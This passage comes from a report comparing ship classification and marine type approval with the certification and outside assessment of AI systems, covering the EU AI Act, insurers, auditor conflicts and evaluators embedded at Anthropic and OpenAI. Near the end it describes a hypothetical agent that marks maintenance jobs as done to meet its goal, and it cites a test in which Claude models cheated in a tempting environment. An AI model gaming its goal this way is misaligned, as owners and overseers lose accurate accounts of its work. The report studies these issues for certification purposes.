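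The maker can't easily avoid this by calling the function a convenience. Amendments of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or automation, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months earlier, include drift and false negatives among such failures, and a missed ship is a false negative.

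For marine equipment, though, the high-risk label has little direct effect. Annex I has two parts. For products under the laws in Section A, such as lifts and toys, makers of high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements themselves. The Marine Equipment Directive is in Section B, where Dastra, a French compliance-software company, lists it as point 16. Article 2(2), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), limits what applies to high-risk systems in Section B products:

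- Article 6(1), the classification rule, which applies to them from 2 August 2028.
- Article 60a, new in 2026, which lets a member state allow tests in real conditions under a plan agreed with the authority.
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and deal with transition and review.
- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments called regulatory sandboxes, but only once the sector's own law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

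The list does not include Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements on risk management, data, records, human oversight and accuracy, or Article 99, which sets the fines.

The European Commission's *Article 105* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, connects the high-risk requirements to ships by adding a paragraph to Article 8 of the Marine Equipment Directive. The Commission must now take those requirements into account when it follows and promotes the development of international standards for marine equipment, and when it adopts its own technical specifications and tests. The duty falls on the Commission, so a maker has nothing new to do until a marine standard changes.

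That may take a long time. The Commission can write its own marine standard only in exceptional circumstances, to remove an unacceptable threat to safety, health or the environment, and only until the IMO acts. A general wish for better AI rules would hardly qualify. The EU's draft proposal to the IMO on AI in navigation equipment is the more likely route. In the 2026 amendments, the EU says laws in Section B will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but it gives no date for marine equipment.

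The position differs between products that may contain very similar software:

| Learned component | EU product law | Effect of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ship recognition inside a merchant ship's radar | Marine Equipment Directive, Section B | Requirements arrive only through marine standards |
| Separate ship-recognition display on the same bridge | Outside that directive | Not high-risk by that route |
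| Collision warning built into a yacht | Recreational Craft Directive, Section A | Direct requirements from 2 August 2028, if the yacht needs third-party assessment |
| Safety shutdown in a wind turbine | Machinery Regulation, in Section B since July 2026 | The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |

The second row describes the camera invented by Koch and colleagues. The directive covers only equipment for which international rules require a flag state's approval, and no such rule covers a ship-recognition camera. The equipment list that took effect on 31 August 2026 has no new items, according to DNV's *Updated Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1434 amending the MED* (2026). The camera therefore can't carry the wheel mark, however well it performs. Under the AI Act, the maker's main duty is to support its staff's understanding of AI.

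### What a radar maker must do today

A maker that puts a learned component in a radar has the same duties as any other radar maker. It needs certificates for the usual modules. For units it makes after 31 August 2026, it must issue a declaration of conformity that follows the new equipment list, as DNV explains.

Article 12 of the European Union's directive sets out the maker's other duties. The maker must keep the technical documents for at least ten years, or for the expected life of the equipment if that is longer. It must take account of design changes and obtain a new assessment where the directive requires one. It must also supply instructions that users can easily understand, including any limitations of use. That requirement is an existing legal basis for stating an operational design domain. If the maker has reason to believe that the product doesn't conform, it must correct, withdraw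 or recall it.

This last duty is limited because conformity means meeting the listed requirements and testing standards, which don't specify a miss rate for learned ship recognition. A maker could discover that its radar's neural network misses a new type of ferry and still argue that the radar conforms.

Late standards have also delayed rules for products that the AI Act covers directly. The EU postponed most high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It cited delays with both the standards and the national authorities. Once the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC finish their AI standards, these could also be used for ships, because the Marine Equipment Directive recognises both bodies as sources of testing standards. An equipment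 regulation would still have to list the standard for a particular product.

### Certifying the organisation with ISO/IEC 42001

While product standards are missing, a manufacturer can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023. Some certifiers that also work in shipping, such as DNV, offer this certification. The organisation has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, control how it develops and uses AI, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor checks this, normally with a visit every year and a new certificate every three years.

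ISO/IEC 42001 certification resembles module D, an audit of the factory, but a radar maker may use module D only after module B, an examination of the radar itself. ISO/IEC 42001 requires no such examination of the product. The camera's maker could therefore hold a valid certificate even if the camera missed one ship in five, as long as the maker had followed its own procedures for assessing and recording the problem.

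A classification society can still use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the society agrees in advance on how a manufacturer may retrain a network, it has to trust the manufacturer's records, separation of training and test data, and handling of failed versions. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can examine all of these. This would save the society some work in assessing the manufacturer, but none in assessing the network's miss rate. The certificate also does not show compliance with the AI Act. The European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286, for that purpose.

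### Exclusions and cover for AI

Insurers could create demand for reports on AI whether or not the law requires them, as Lloyd's underwriters once did for reports on ships. So far, many insurers have found it easier to exclude AI risks from their policies.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for some professional and directors' liability policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. An insurer that excludes AI doesn't need to find out how well a system works, so these exclusions create no demand for a certificate.

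Marine policies commonly exclude losses from computers used to inflict harm but preserve cover when nobody intended harm, as in LMA5403, a clause that the London market published in 2019. If a ship-recognition network overlooks a tanker and the ships collide, a hull insurer using this clause would normally treat the loss as if an officer had overlooked the tanker. If an attacker deceived the network, the insurer could refuse to pay. Hull insurers therefore already carry the risk of ordinary errors by learned components, often without knowing which ships have them.

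Some specialist insurers do ask for something like a condition report. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover for AI performance since 2018. Its experts examine the model and its test results and agree a performance level with the provider, and Munich Re pays if the model falls below that level. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a similar product with underwriters at Lloyd's in 2025. Such a policy for a ship camera might pay if the detection rate fell from 95% to below 90%. To measure that rate, the insurer would need a labelled sample of pictures from service, which a classification society also needs to detect drift.

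### AIUC-1 and its yearly certificate

AIUC-1 is the closest attempt to join a standard, an audit and insurance in the way the early underwriters did. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched it in 2025 for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year and requires new tests at least every three months.

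That schedule suits software that changes often much better than a five-year type approval does. AIUC-1 also tests a particular product, so it resembles a ship survey more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does. ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, obtained insurance for its agents in early 2026 after a certification that involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult situations.

An underwriter can use those tests to find an agent's weaknesses, but not to calculate a premium. Testers deliberately choose difficult attacks, so the success rate of those attacks doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations will go wrong. The standard was also written for agents built on language models, so a shipowner couldn't use it to insure a camera.

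### Few losses on record, and many copies

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how many losses occurred and how many systems were in use. Ship insurers have both figures. Allianz's *Safety and Shipping Review* (2025) counted 27 total losses in 2024, in a world fleet of roughly 100,000 ships. The public AI Incident Database lists more than a thousand incidents, mostly from press reports, but it doesn't record how many systems ran without trouble, and few entries give an insured loss. Court decisions add isolated amounts, such as the 812 Canadian dollars that a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay in 2024 after its chatbot misdescribed a fare rule.

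Experience also becomes outdated quickly. By the rule of three, an insurer needs about 3,000 years of use without a claim to show that claims occur less than once in 1,000 years of use. If the developer replaces the model every six months, 6,000 copies have to run at the same time to accumulate that much use for one version.

Even then, the calculation holds only if the copies fail independently, and copies of one model may all fail on the same day. Consider an insurer with N policies, each with a probability p of a claim in a year. If ρ is the average correlation between two policyholders' claims, the variance of the number of claims is

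Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 policies and a 1% chance of a claim on each, the insurer expects ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about three, and a year with more than 20 claims should occur less than once in 500 years. If the correlation between policies is 0.05, the standard deviation rises to 22. Selling more policies barely helps, because the standard deviation can't fall below 2.2 times the expected number of claims. The insurer has to hold far more capital or limit how many of its customers use the same model.

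Ordinary software has already caused such an event. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Parametrix, a firm that models such losses, estimated that the crash directly cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of it.

Hull insurers could start collecting the missing data without waiting for a standard. They already require owners to maintain class, and could also require them to report which model version each ship runs, how many hours the model has operated and every collision or near miss involving it. Within a few years, insurers would know the losses, the hours of use and how many of the ships they insure carry the same model.

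## Who pays the certifier and who answers for its errors

Insurers, flag states and charterers rely on a ship's class, but the owner pays for it and chooses the classification society. The owner can also move the ship to another society if a surveyor requires more steel to be replaced than the owner wants. A manufacturer that wants type approval has the same freedom. A society that turns away poor ships and products protects its reputation but loses the fees to a more lenient society.

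Applying to several societies also gives a weak product more chances to pass, just as submitting several versions to one authority does. If a substandard camera with a 5% chance of passing went to all twelve members of IACS, and the results were independent, it would have a 46% chance of at least one approval. The EU's Marine Equipment Directive prevents this for the equipment it covers. Under module B, the maker declares in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies tell each other which certificates they have refused. The ship-recognition camera that Koch and colleagues invented is outside the directive, so its maker would not have to make this declaration.

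### The Erika and the Prestige

The 24-year-old tanker *Erika* broke in two in a storm off Brittany on 12 December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The owner had moved it from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998, and RINA renewed its class after repairs at a shipyard in Montenegro. Less than a month before the loss, a RINA surveyor examined the ship in Sicily, found corrosion and asked for the steel's thickness to be measured by January 2000, but the ship kept its class and sailed.

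French accident investigators blamed the 1999 sinking of the tanker Erika on severe corrosion around a ballast tank. In 2008 a Paris criminal court convicted the ship's classification society, RINA, of causing pollution, along with the owner, the manager and the oil company Total. It found that RINA had renewed the class certificate after an inspection that fell below professional standards. The court fined RINA €375,000 and ordered the defendants to pay €192 million in damages. An appeal court raised the damages to about €200 million, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

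The surveyor in Sicily had noticed the corrosion but let the owner delay having it measured. Paying customers can influence such a decision without anyone falsifying a report, because a surveyor can usually defend allowing two more months.

The *Prestige*, a tanker built in 1976, suffered hull damage off Galicia in November 2002, broke up six days later and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil. ABS, its classification society, had carried out the ship's renewal survey in Guangzhou in 2001, where the shipyard replaced a large amount of steel, and an annual survey in Dubai six months before the loss. Port inspectors in western Europe had not examined the ship since 1999. A Spanish court concluded in 2013 that nobody could establish exactly why the hull had failed.

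The EU responded to the two losses mainly with stricter rules for the ships themselves. It brought forward the phase-out of single-hull tankers and, after the *Prestige*, barred them from carrying heavy fuel oil to its ports. It also set up the European Maritime Safety Agency, whose inspectors now check the classification societies. IACS tightened its surveys of older tankers and requires at least two surveyors for the renewal surveys of large ones. A second surveyor makes it harder for an owner to pressure the first, although the same society employs both.

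### Changing society, audits and recognition

Insurers favour ships classed with IACS members, so a classification society has good reason to avoid expulsion. But IACS rarely expels members. The best-known recent case, the expulsion of the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping in March 2022, followed the invasion of Ukraine and had nothing to do with poor surveys.

When a ship changes society, IACS rules also require the old society to pass on a file with the ship's survey status and any outstanding conditions of class. The new society must make sure that overdue surveys and repairs are complete, and it carries out its own entry survey, which is more thorough for older ships. An owner can therefore no longer escape a repair by moving to another member. But a transfer file could not have stopped the owner of the *Prestige* or the *Erika* from hoping for a more lenient surveyor at the next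 inspection. For a learned component, the file should include every failed test and the incident logs from service.

Independent certification bodies also audit IACS members against the association's quality scheme, and EU law required the recognised societies to set up an independent body to assess their quality systems, which they did in 2010. These auditors check whether a society follows its own procedures. The societies fund them, so the auditors have the same conflict of interest as the societies.

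The European Commission's assessments avoid this problem because the society neither chooses nor pays the inspectors, who come from the European Maritime Safety Agency. Under Regulation 391/2009, the Commission assesses every recognised society at least every two years. It can fine a society up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the activities the regulation covers, and it can withdraw the society's recognition. The regulation also forbids shipowners and shipbuilders to control a society, and a society may not depend substantially on a single company for its revenue. A society can still try to please its customers in general, because these last two rules only prevent any one customer from controlling it.

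The European Commission will hesitate to withdraw a classification society's recognition, because a large society classes thousands of ships and all those under EU flags would need another society at once. Fines are easier to impose, but the Commission first has to show that the society failed in its duties. Inspectors can check a survey report on a corroded frame against the steel, but to check the approval of a camera they would need the test pictures. A society should therefore have to keep these pictures for as long as the approved cameras remain in use.

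### What port inspectors can measure

The most public check on the societies comes from port inspections. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among European maritime authorities and Canada, publishes how often its inspectors detain ships for faults they attribute to each society. It places each society in one of four groups, from high to very low performance. A poor record raises the risk rating of the society's ships, so inspectors check them more often. This gives owners a reason to avoid lax societies.

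The grouping allows for chance. If inspectors have examined N of a society's ships over three years, the middle group covers the number of such detentions in the range

Np ± (0.5 + 1.645 √(Np(1 − p))), with p = 0.02.

A society with 60 inspections, the minimum for appearing on the list, falls below the middle group if it has four detentions. To reach the top group, it needs about 180 inspections, even with no detentions. A society with 10,000 inspections can have 176 detentions and still be in the top group. The list therefore identifies very bad societies but doesn't distinguish well between the large ones, and most of the big IACS members are in the top group.

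A port inspector also has only a few hours with the ship and rarely sees the inside of a ballast tank. The method would work even less well for learned components, because a ship at the quay has no encounters with other ships in which to test its camera. A more useful public record would list each approved model under the name of the society that approved it, with its hours of service and the ships it is known to have failed to detect.

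Large tanker spills fell from an average of 7.7 a year in the 1990s to 3.2 in the 2000s and 1.8 in the 2010s, according to the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, which advises on spills. Better surveys probably contributed, but double hulls, port inspections and oil companies' own vetting of tankers also spread over this period, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from supervising classification societies.

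### What a mistake costs the society

Courts have seldom made classification societies pay for the full consequences of a bad survey. When the cruise ship *Sundancer* sank, its owner sued ABS for $264 million over certificates for which ABS had charged $85,000. A US appeals court rejected the claim in 1993, partly because such a fee could hardly cover a guarantee of the whole ship. In another case, a surveyor let the cracked *Nicholas H* sail after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo a week later. The House of Lords held in 1995 that the surveyor's society owed the cargo owners no duty of care, reasoning that such a duty would add another expensive layer of insurance to shipping.

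Spain sued ABS in New York in 2003 for about a billion dollars over the *Prestige*. In 2012 the appeal court was willing to assume that a classification society has a duty to coastal states not to act recklessly, but it held that Spain lacked enough evidence of recklessness for a trial, so Spain recovered nothing from ABS. France sued ABS separately in its own courts, and its highest civil court ruled in 2019 that ABS couldn't use a flag state's immunity to avoid a claim about classification.

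A classification society can claim immunity because it often acts for a flag state, and one country's courts normally don't judge the official acts of another. The European Court of Justice considered such a claim in *LG v Rina* (2020), which concerned the *Al Salam Boccaccio '98*, a Panamanian ferry that sank in the Red Sea in 2006 with the loss of more than 1,000 lives. Survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa, and RINA claimed immunity because it had surveyed the ship for Panama. The court observed that RINA worked for a fee under a private contract and only checked the ship against requirements that others had set. The Italian court could therefore hear the case unless it found that RINA had exercised public powers. The judgment addressed only jurisdiction, so the claimants still had to prove that RINA was at fault.

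Notified bodies face similar claims. TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that national law determines when a notified body must compensate patients, and French courts later held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence.

A rough calculation shows why liability alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a lenient survey keeps a customer who will pay €50,000 a year for ten years, and adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster. Leniency earns the society €500,000, so the society loses money on average only if a disaster would cost it more than €500 million. The total damages in the *Erika* case were less than half of that. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from the society's fear of losing its other customers.

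Claims over learned components would be harder still to prove. After a collision, an expert can show that a camera missed the other ship, but an approval that permits 5% misses doesn't guarantee that the camera will detect any particular ship. A claimant would have to show that the society's test was inadequate, for instance because it counted 984 frames of the same tanker as independent results. Such a claim is easier to decide if the society recorded how it chose and counted its test encounters, whether or not the society was careful.

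### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, on what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. The state required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the regulator.

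The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group continued to hire their own auditors. For the 233 factories in the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then revisited some of the factories without warning to repeat the measurements, in what the researchers call back-checks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

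Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where an auditor would place an invented number. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

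Some audit firms worked in both groups during the experiment, and they reported more honestly for the factories that had not hired them, so they evidently knew how to measure correctly. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in its rules in 2015.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. Credit ratings provide separate evidence on payment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines the 1970s, when Moody's began charging bond issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's did. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's for the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's made the same change, its ratings rose to match.

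These results don't prove that ship surveyors falsify their findings at anything like the Gujarat rate. The Indian auditors had little reputation to lose, whereas a society's business depends on its reputation. Random assignment would also be harder at sea, because a society keeps a ship's history for decades and needs a surveyor in whichever port the ship visits. It would suit type approval better. The manufacturer could pay into a central fund, and the fund could choose among the societies qualified to test that kind of product.

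Back-checks would be simpler to introduce because they don't change who hires whom. A second society could retest one approved camera in ten on its own encounters. Fifty-nine encounters in busy waters take little more than a day. If a society wrongly approved 20 cameras, there would be an 88% chance of at least one being retested. A short retest can miss a camera only slightly below standard, but it would expose invented results.

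### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers are now setting up outside assessment of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks that nobody specified individually. Some of it falls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now represents Elon Musk's AI business. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company runs internal controls, an internal team checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

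In October, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave equipment, workspace and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what belongs in them. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts access and tokens, meaning free use of the models.

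METR's first reports under the arrangement appeared in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was evidently free to disagree publicly with the company that had given it access.

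Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no redactions mattered to METR's conclusions except any that the report noted. The later assessment covered how much AI speeds up a company's research, which is more commercially sensitive. Deeper access may still mean that assessors rely on evidence outsiders can't see.

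OpenAI chose four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week assignment. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the individual staff and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

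| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, including the individual staff | Each company |
| Who pays? | No fee; Anthropic provides access and workspace | No fee; OpenAI provides computing and workspace | The company hires the auditor |
| What can the company keep out of the report? | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | No common rule announced |
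| Who can withhold approval? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

METR and Transluce charge no fee, so they depend less on their clients' money than a classification society does. But they depend on the company for access. An assessor that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, much as a surveyor may fear losing a shipowner's business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company. An evaluator that can work only with the company's permission is not fully independent operationally.

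The last row of the table shows the largest difference from shipping. A society can suspend class, after which the ship normally can't trade. METR could publish its doubts about the warning threshold, but no certificate depended on its answer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the companies. METR discloses the ties and shares a research centre with some AI company staff. The objection about authority is the most serious, because more staff or stricter rules on friendships wouldn't fix it. Anthropic compares the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and their regulator can order the bank to change.

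Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Critics had already said that the programme fell far short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A ship surveyor can refuse to renew a certificate if the owner won't open a ballast tank, whereas Apollo's remedy is to explain the limits of its work in public, a right it had insisted on in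 advance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and makes the fair point that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Transluce's published terms also let outsiders judge how much weight its report deserves, which shipowners' contracts with classification societies seldom do.

### The auditors promised by the end of the year

The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor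 model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

The deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. Each company also sets its own standards, whereas the insurers' committee at Lloyd's at least graded every ship on the same scale. Six auditors using six sets of standards could all report satisfactory controls without anyone being able to compare the companies.

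OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of meeting the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. A nonprofit that accepts no fee may therefore take the place of a hired auditor. That is better for independence than a commercial contract, but it leaves open who will pay when six companies need regular assessments and not just pilots. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators.

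None of the arrangements has the random assignment, central payment or back-checks used in the Gujarat experiment. Central payment would be the easiest to add, through a levy on the six companies. Random assignment makes less sense because there are so few assessors and their skills differ. For a back-check, a second assessor could examine the unredacted evidence behind some of the first one's conclusions and publish only whether it agreed with them. That would protect the companies' secrets and give readers a reason to trust a report whose evidence they can't see.

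### Too few assessors and no common standards

Few people are qualified to assess large AI models, because assessors need to understand how developers train and test them, and most people with that experience work for the developers or used to. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the particular system and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Classification societies have long recruited surveyors from shipyards and ships, so a shared background does not in itself disqualify an assessor. But AI assessors come from a smaller field than surveyors, who have thousands of colleagues and possible employers, so an AI assessor may be judging friends or a future employer.

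Cooling-off periods would help, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them among its protocols, along with disclosure of conflicts. But a long period keeps experienced people out of a field that lacks them. An assessor could more easily accept a one-year ban on working for the assessed company than a ban on working for any developer.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. On this view, a report should lay out its evidence so that others can challenge it, since an auditor's verdict alone would rest on personal judgement. The redactions at Anthropic are a drawback because they withhold some of that evidence.

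Professional standards can still cover how assessors work before anyone agrees on what they should measure. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document its access and restrictions at OpenAI. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposed a code of ethics and a skills framework as steps towards certifying or registering individual professionals. An assessor who could lose a licence would face a penalty that doesn't depend on the client. A register of competent people would also help classification societies, whose surveyors mostly trained as engineers or naval architects, not in machine learning.

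### Selling advice to the company under assessment

A certifier has a further conflict of interest if it also sells advice or software. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created a public board, funded by a levy on companies and brokers, to inspect the auditors. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, likewise forbids them to consult for their clients.

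In September 2026, a month before it announced METR's access, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, that would seem hard to reconcile with such rules. Under the partnership, described in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, and in December 2025 the two companies had announced a partnership to sell services based on Claude and train about 30,000 Accenture staff. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. As Anthropic points out, embedded evaluation has neither standards nor a settled way to fund it, which is a reason to give the most sensitive judgements to an evaluator with a smaller financial stake in the results.

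Some of the smaller assessors have products too. Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and Transluce offers a tool for analysing agent behaviour. It is sensible for an assessor to use its own tool in an assessment, but not to recommend that the client buy it.

Many classification societies have a conflict of interest because they also sell engineering advice and software. They do so through separate departments or companies, which works tolerably well for hull design, where a society has many engineers. But a society with five machine-learning specialists may have to use the same people to advise a camera's maker on its training data and then to judge the camera. They would be reluctant to fail a camera whose weaknesses came from their own advice. The society could instead keep the advisory work and have another society test the camera.

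## Where general-purpose models and agents break the method

Another classification society can retest a camera because everybody agrees that its task is to find ships. A large language model has no such agreed task, since people use the same model to summarise contracts, write programs and explain engine alarms, and its developer never specified these uses individually.

Bureau Veritas left language models out of the scope of NI692, its guidelines for machine learning, but the document's table of model types still includes them and lists "perplexity" as one measure of their performance. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, so it is little help to a chief engineer who needs to know whether the model's maintenance advice is right.

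### What certifiers have covered since

No classification society or energy certifier appears to have published requirements written for language models. DNV's 2023 recommended practice for AI-enabled systems comes closest, but it predates the wide use of agents. DNV has since written a position paper on AI in energy networks. According to OE Digital's *DNV calls for stronger AI assurance in energy grids*, DNV wants such systems to behave predictably and remain under control. A certifier would still have to turn those aims into tests.

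*Lloyd’s Register expands AI readiness benchmarking* (Strong, 2026) reports that Lloyd's Register added an assessment of "AI readiness" to its digital benchmarking tool in November 2026. The tool assesses the AI readiness of maritime organisations, not models. Societies also use language models. DNV has used them to search its own rules, and *ClassNK Launches Survey Compass AI Assistant for Ship Management* (Marine Link, 2026) describes an assistant that answers owners' questions about surveys with links to the source documents. An owner can check such an answer in a minute, so these tools don't set a precedent for approving a model that acts on board.

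The nearest precedent for an AI system that controls engines is VesselWise, made by three HD Hyundai companies for gas carriers. It coordinates machinery such as generator engines, air lubrication and wind propulsion to save fuel, according to Marine Link's *HD Hyundai Group’s Next-Gen Autonomous Tech Reaches Certification Milestone* (2025). The shipping site Sea and Job reports that ABS gave VesselWise approval in principle after reviewing it against ABS requirements for autonomous and remote-control functions. ABS could apply those requirements because VesselWise has a defined job and a known list of machinery.

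### An agent in the engine room

Suppose a company builds an agent for a cargo ship's engine room. It consists of a general-purpose language model and software that lets the model use tools. At first the agent has tools to read the engine logs, search the manuals and draft maintenance orders, and the chief engineer approves or rejects each draft.

A year later the owner, pleased with the drafts, adds a tool that changes engine settings. The agent can now adjust fuel injection timing and the feed rate of the cylinders' lubricating oil. Too much oil wastes money, and too little can ruin the cylinder liners.

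An agent that drafts work for an engineer can be allowed to adjust the main engine without any change to the model's parameters. In Bureau Veritas's codes, the system then goes from A1, which only recommends, to A3, which acts without approval. The agent could be in IACS's category I while an engineer checks its work, but it belongs in category II or III once it adjusts the main engine.

Type approval needs a fixed function, a bounded set of conditions, a representative test and a stable version. The pump controller meets all four requirements. Its function is to start a standby pump, and it operates within a rated range of voltage and temperature. We can infer from tests at the extremes how it behaves in between, and its software stays as approved until somebody records a change.

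### Tasks, goals and permissions

The method assumes a fixed function, which a language model on its own doesn't have. The company can give it one by narrowing the application. For example, it could require the agent to read the last 24 hours of data, then either draft an order for one of 30 listed faults or report that it found none. A tester can then mark each answer right or wrong.

The owner wanted a general-purpose model because it might recognise a fault that nobody had listed, but an approval limited to 30 listed faults wouldn't cover that. If those 30 are enough, a conventional program may do the job as well and be much easier to approve.

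An agent's function is harder to define because the owner sets a goal and the agent selects the steps. If the goal is to reduce the number of overdue maintenance jobs, an agent could draft better orders, or it could mark the jobs as done. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of two Claude models in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. The researchers built the environment to tempt the models, so these rates don't carry over to an engine room, but they do show that a certifier can't infer an agent's function from the goal its owner set.

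Permissions are a firmer basis. An agent without a tool for closing jobs can't close them, whatever its goal, unless it can reach the database another way. The approved function should therefore list every action the agent can take. That list is short for the drafting agent. Once the agent controls engine settings, the certifier also has to consider how they combine, and five settings with ten levels each give 100,000 combinations.

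### Logs that contain instructions

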